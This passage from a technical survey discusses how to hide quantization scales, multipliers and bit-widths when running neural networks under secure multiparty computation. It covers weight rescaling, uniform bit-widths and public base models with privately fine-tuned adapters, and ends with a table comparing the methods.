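| Layer | True multiplier | Largest integer weight after folding in the multiplier | Public multiplier |
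|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 127 · 0.004 · 4,096 ≈ 2,081 | 2^−12 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 127 · 0.002 · 4,096 ≈ 1,040 | 2^−12 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 127 · 0.005 · 4,096 ≈ 2,601 | 2^−12 |

The public multipliers are now identical. This loses almost no precision because the new integers are larger. The owner can fold in a separate multiplier for each channel in the same way, which also hides the ratios between channels.

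The overhead depends on the protocol. With secret sharing, the ring only has to hold the final sum, which is about 2^20 for an output of 255, so a 32-bit ring is more than large enough. In a protocol that uses one oblivious transfer per weight bit, each weight would need 13 transfers instead of 8.

The shared power of two must also suit every model. If a layer's true multiplier were 0.00005, its largest integer would be only 26, and the layer would lose more than two bits of precision. A public multiplier of 2^−16 would prevent this but use four more bits of the ring.

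When a network adds two arrays, the ratio of their scales could still leak. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* notes that the owner can give both arrays the same scale, which makes rescaling unnecessary but may require further training.

### Rescaling the network before quantization

An owner who must publish the weight scales themselves can first change the weights without changing what the network computes. If a neuron uses ReLU, the owner can multiply its incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c. The neuron's output becomes c times as large, and the next layer cancels the change.

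Suppose a network has two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output. The largest weight is 1.6 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second. With c = 0.25, both become 0.4:

| | Original | Equal maxima | Maxima of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights | 1.6, −0.8 | 0.4, −0.2 | 1, −0.5 |
| First-layer bias | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Hidden value for the inputs 1 and 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Second-layer weight | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
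| Output | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

The common value of 0.4 still reveals the geometric mean of the two original maxima. To reach a value agreed for all models, such as 1, the owner also has to rescale the output. In the last column, the output is 6.25 times as large as before. This does not change a classifier's predicted class, but a client that needs the original outputs has to know the factor of 6.25, which again reveals the geometric mean.

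*Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues, 2019) developed this kind of rescaling to improve accuracy. The method chooses a separate c for each neuron so that its largest incoming and outgoing weights match, and repeats this for neighboring layers until the values settle. All layers in an unbroken chain then have the same largest weight. The algebra implies that this rescaling could also be used for confidentiality, but nobody appears to have tested it.

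Rescaling can greatly improve a quantized network's accuracy. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* reports that MobileNetV2 classifies 71.7% of images correctly at full precision but only 0.1% with 8-bit numbers and one weight scale per layer. Rescaling raises this to 69.9%, and also correcting the biases raises it to 70.9%. Using one scale per channel instead gives 70.7%. A rescaled network can therefore use one scale per layer, which reveals no ratios between channels. The owner rescales the network once, before sharing it, so inference takes no longer.

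### Where rescaling fails

Like the disguise described earlier, rescaling a whole layer leaves the public multipliers unchanged. Even if every weight scale has an agreed value, an observer can still calculate the multipliers from the activation scales. Rescaling therefore reduces what a full list of scales leaks to what the multipliers alone leak. It does not help in a protocol like that of Biswas and colleagues, which publishes only multipliers.

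**ReLU6.** Nagel and colleagues note that the points at which an activation function clips its values must be rescaled too. If the owner halves a neuron's incoming weights, ReLU6 has to clip at 3 instead of 6. This undoes the protection. Suppose the weight scale was 0.004 and falls to 0.002, while the output scale falls from 6/255 to 3/255. The multiplier is then

0.002 · (6/255)/(3/255) = 0.004,

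which is the original weight scale. If neurons in the same layer have different factors, they also need different clipping points, and the owner would have to keep these secret.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the owner cannot rescale one without the other. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* therefore applies rescaling only within each block. This can give the layers inside a block equal maxima, but the maxima may still differ between blocks. To rescale across blocks, the owner would need one common factor for all the arrays being added.

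**Transformers.** Rescaling requires an activation function whose output doubles when its input doubles. GELU lacks this property, since it turns 1 into 0.84 and 2 into 1.95, not 1.68. Layer normalization divides by the spread of its inputs, which removes any factor they share. If the owner doubled all the inputs and halved the next layer's weights, that layer's output would be half as large as it should be. Changing only one input would alter the mean and spread, and therefore every output. Batch normalization is not an obstacle, because the owner can fold it into the weights first.

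**Activation ranges.** Making weight ranges more uniform can make activation ranges less uniform. Suppose the largest incoming weights of two neurons are 0.8 and 0.2, and both neurons have activations of up to 2. Multiplying the second neuron's weights by 4 makes the weight ranges equal, but raises its activations to as much as 8. If both neurons share an activation scale, that scale has to be four times as large, so the first neuron loses two bits of precision.

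Large biases have a similar effect. Nagel and colleagues reduce it by subtracting a constant from a neuron's bias and adding the equivalent amount to the next layer's biases. They choose the constant so that about 99.9% of the neuron's values are above it, assuming a normal distribution. This is the bias correction in the MobileNetV2 results above.

### The same bit-widths in every layer

Using the same bit-width everywhere hides which layers are most sensitive to rounding, and *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* notes that more hardware supports it. The white paper's results without further training show how many bits a network needs. Each row quantizes only the weights or only the activations, with one scale per channel for weights:

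| | Full precision | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, weights | 69.7% | 69.7% | 69.2% | 54.7% |
| ResNet18, activations | 69.7% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 59.1% |
| MobileNetV2, weights | 71.7% | 71.5% | 68.9% | 27.2% |
| MobileNetV2, activations | 71.7% | 71.4% | 68.9% | 30.9% |

Using 8 bits for every layer hardly reduces accuracy, so the main drawback is the extra communication for layers that would otherwise use 2 or 4 bits. Using 4 bits for every layer would require less communication, but these networks would then need further training to be useful.

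Every layer can also use the same accumulator width. With 8-bit numbers, the longest dot products in ResNet-50 have 4,608 terms and need 29 bits, while a layer with 64 terms needs only 22, so a 32-bit accumulator is large enough for both. In a protocol whose communication is proportional to this width, using 32 bits would add about 10% to the communication for the larger layer and 45% for the smaller one. Systems that already use one ring for the whole network would need no extra communication.

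### Public base models with private fine-tuning

Public parameters reveal less if most of the model is already public. An owner who fine-tunes a public model can keep only the new weights secret. The scales of the public weights then reveal nothing new, because an observer could calculate them from the weights.

Capano and colleagues use low-rank adaptation. A layer's public weight matrix W stays fixed, and the owner adds the product of two much smaller matrices, A and B. For an input X, the layer computes

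X·W + (X·A)·B,

leaving out a constant factor. Normally the owner trains both A and B. Capano and colleagues fix A in advance and train only B, so about 99% of the parameters can stay public. The two servers hold X in secret-shared form and can multiply it by W and A without communicating. Only the multiplication by B requires messages.

RoBERTa's linear layers took 10.4 seconds and 1.43 gigabytes of communication on a local network when everything was secret, and 2.3 seconds and 0.02 gigabytes when only B was secret. The whole classification still took 32.6 seconds, because activation functions and other nonlinear steps take most of the time.

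Training so few weights can reduce accuracy. Capano and colleagues also add noise during training to protect the fine-tuning data, so they compare their method with ordinary low-rank adaptation at the same level of protection. Both methods were 92.2% accurate at judging film reviews. On MNLI, a large data set about whether one sentence follows from another, their method reached 78.6%, compared with 83.5% for ordinary low-rank adaptation. They suggest that limiting training to 10 passes through the data may explain the gap.

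The secret part needs an uninformative scale too. Capano and colleagues use 16 fractional bits for everything, so the scale of B reveals nothing. A scale calibrated to B would show roughly how much fine-tuning changed each layer, which is what the owner wants to protect. The servers can also infer the dimensions of B from the public shape of A.

In *CRYPTPEFT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the client runs the public model on its own computer without encryption. It sends secret-shared intermediate results to a small private network, called an adapter, which produces the classification. The adapter sends nothing back to the public model, because the client would have to see any returned values to continue its computation.

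This one-way design works poorly with ordinary adapters. With low-rank adaptation, accuracy on photographs of house numbers fell from 91.8% to 63.2%. Xia and colleagues designed an adapter with its own attention layer, and this adapter reached 90.3%. On CIFAR-100, their system reached 85.5% accuracy and took 2.3 seconds to classify an image over a simulated wide-area network. Low-rank adaptation with the whole model under encryption reached 87.4% accuracy but took 546 seconds.

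The adapter's shape can reveal something about the task. Xia and colleagues search for the best number of attention heads, internal size and number of adapters for each data set. In their faster configuration for wide-area networks, each of the five data sets got a different shape, so anyone who knew the five results could tell which data set the owner had used. Clients usually know what a service is for, but an owner who wanted to hide the task could use the same shape for every task and lose some speed or accuracy.

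Both systems openly reveal which base model the owner used, so their protection depends entirely on how hard the small private part is to extract.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares these methods with the hiding protocols from the previous two sections. The layer sizes are public in every case, at least for the part of the network that runs under encryption.

| Method | What else stays visible | Cost |
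|---|---|---|
| One precision for every model | Ring size and fractional bits, the same for all models | Twice the communication if 32 bits are not enough |
| One power of two per layer | Each layer's range or multiplier to within a factor of two | Less than one bit of precision |
| The same power of two for every layer | A constant | Longer integer weights; untested for 8-bit networks |
| Rescaling, based on Nagel and colleagues | Multipliers, and any differences between blocks | No extra running time; limited to certain activation functions |
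| Uniform bit-widths and accumulators | One bit-width and one accumulator size | Little accuracy at 8 bits, but no savings from narrower layers |
| Public base model, Capano and colleagues | Base model, matrix A and size of B | Up to 4.9 percentage points of accuracy |
| Public base model, Xia and colleagues | Base model and adapter shape | About 2 percentage points on CIFAR-100; much faster |
| Secret-shared scales, Dalskov and colleagues | Ring size and upper limit on the shift | An estimated 30% more data with three servers |
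| Private lookup tables, Lu and colleagues | Table sizes | 482 GB of preparation per ResNet-50 image in the client-server form |
| BERT protocol, Lu and colleagues | Table sizes and embeddings | Average score of 82.9 instead of 87.2, because of low precision |
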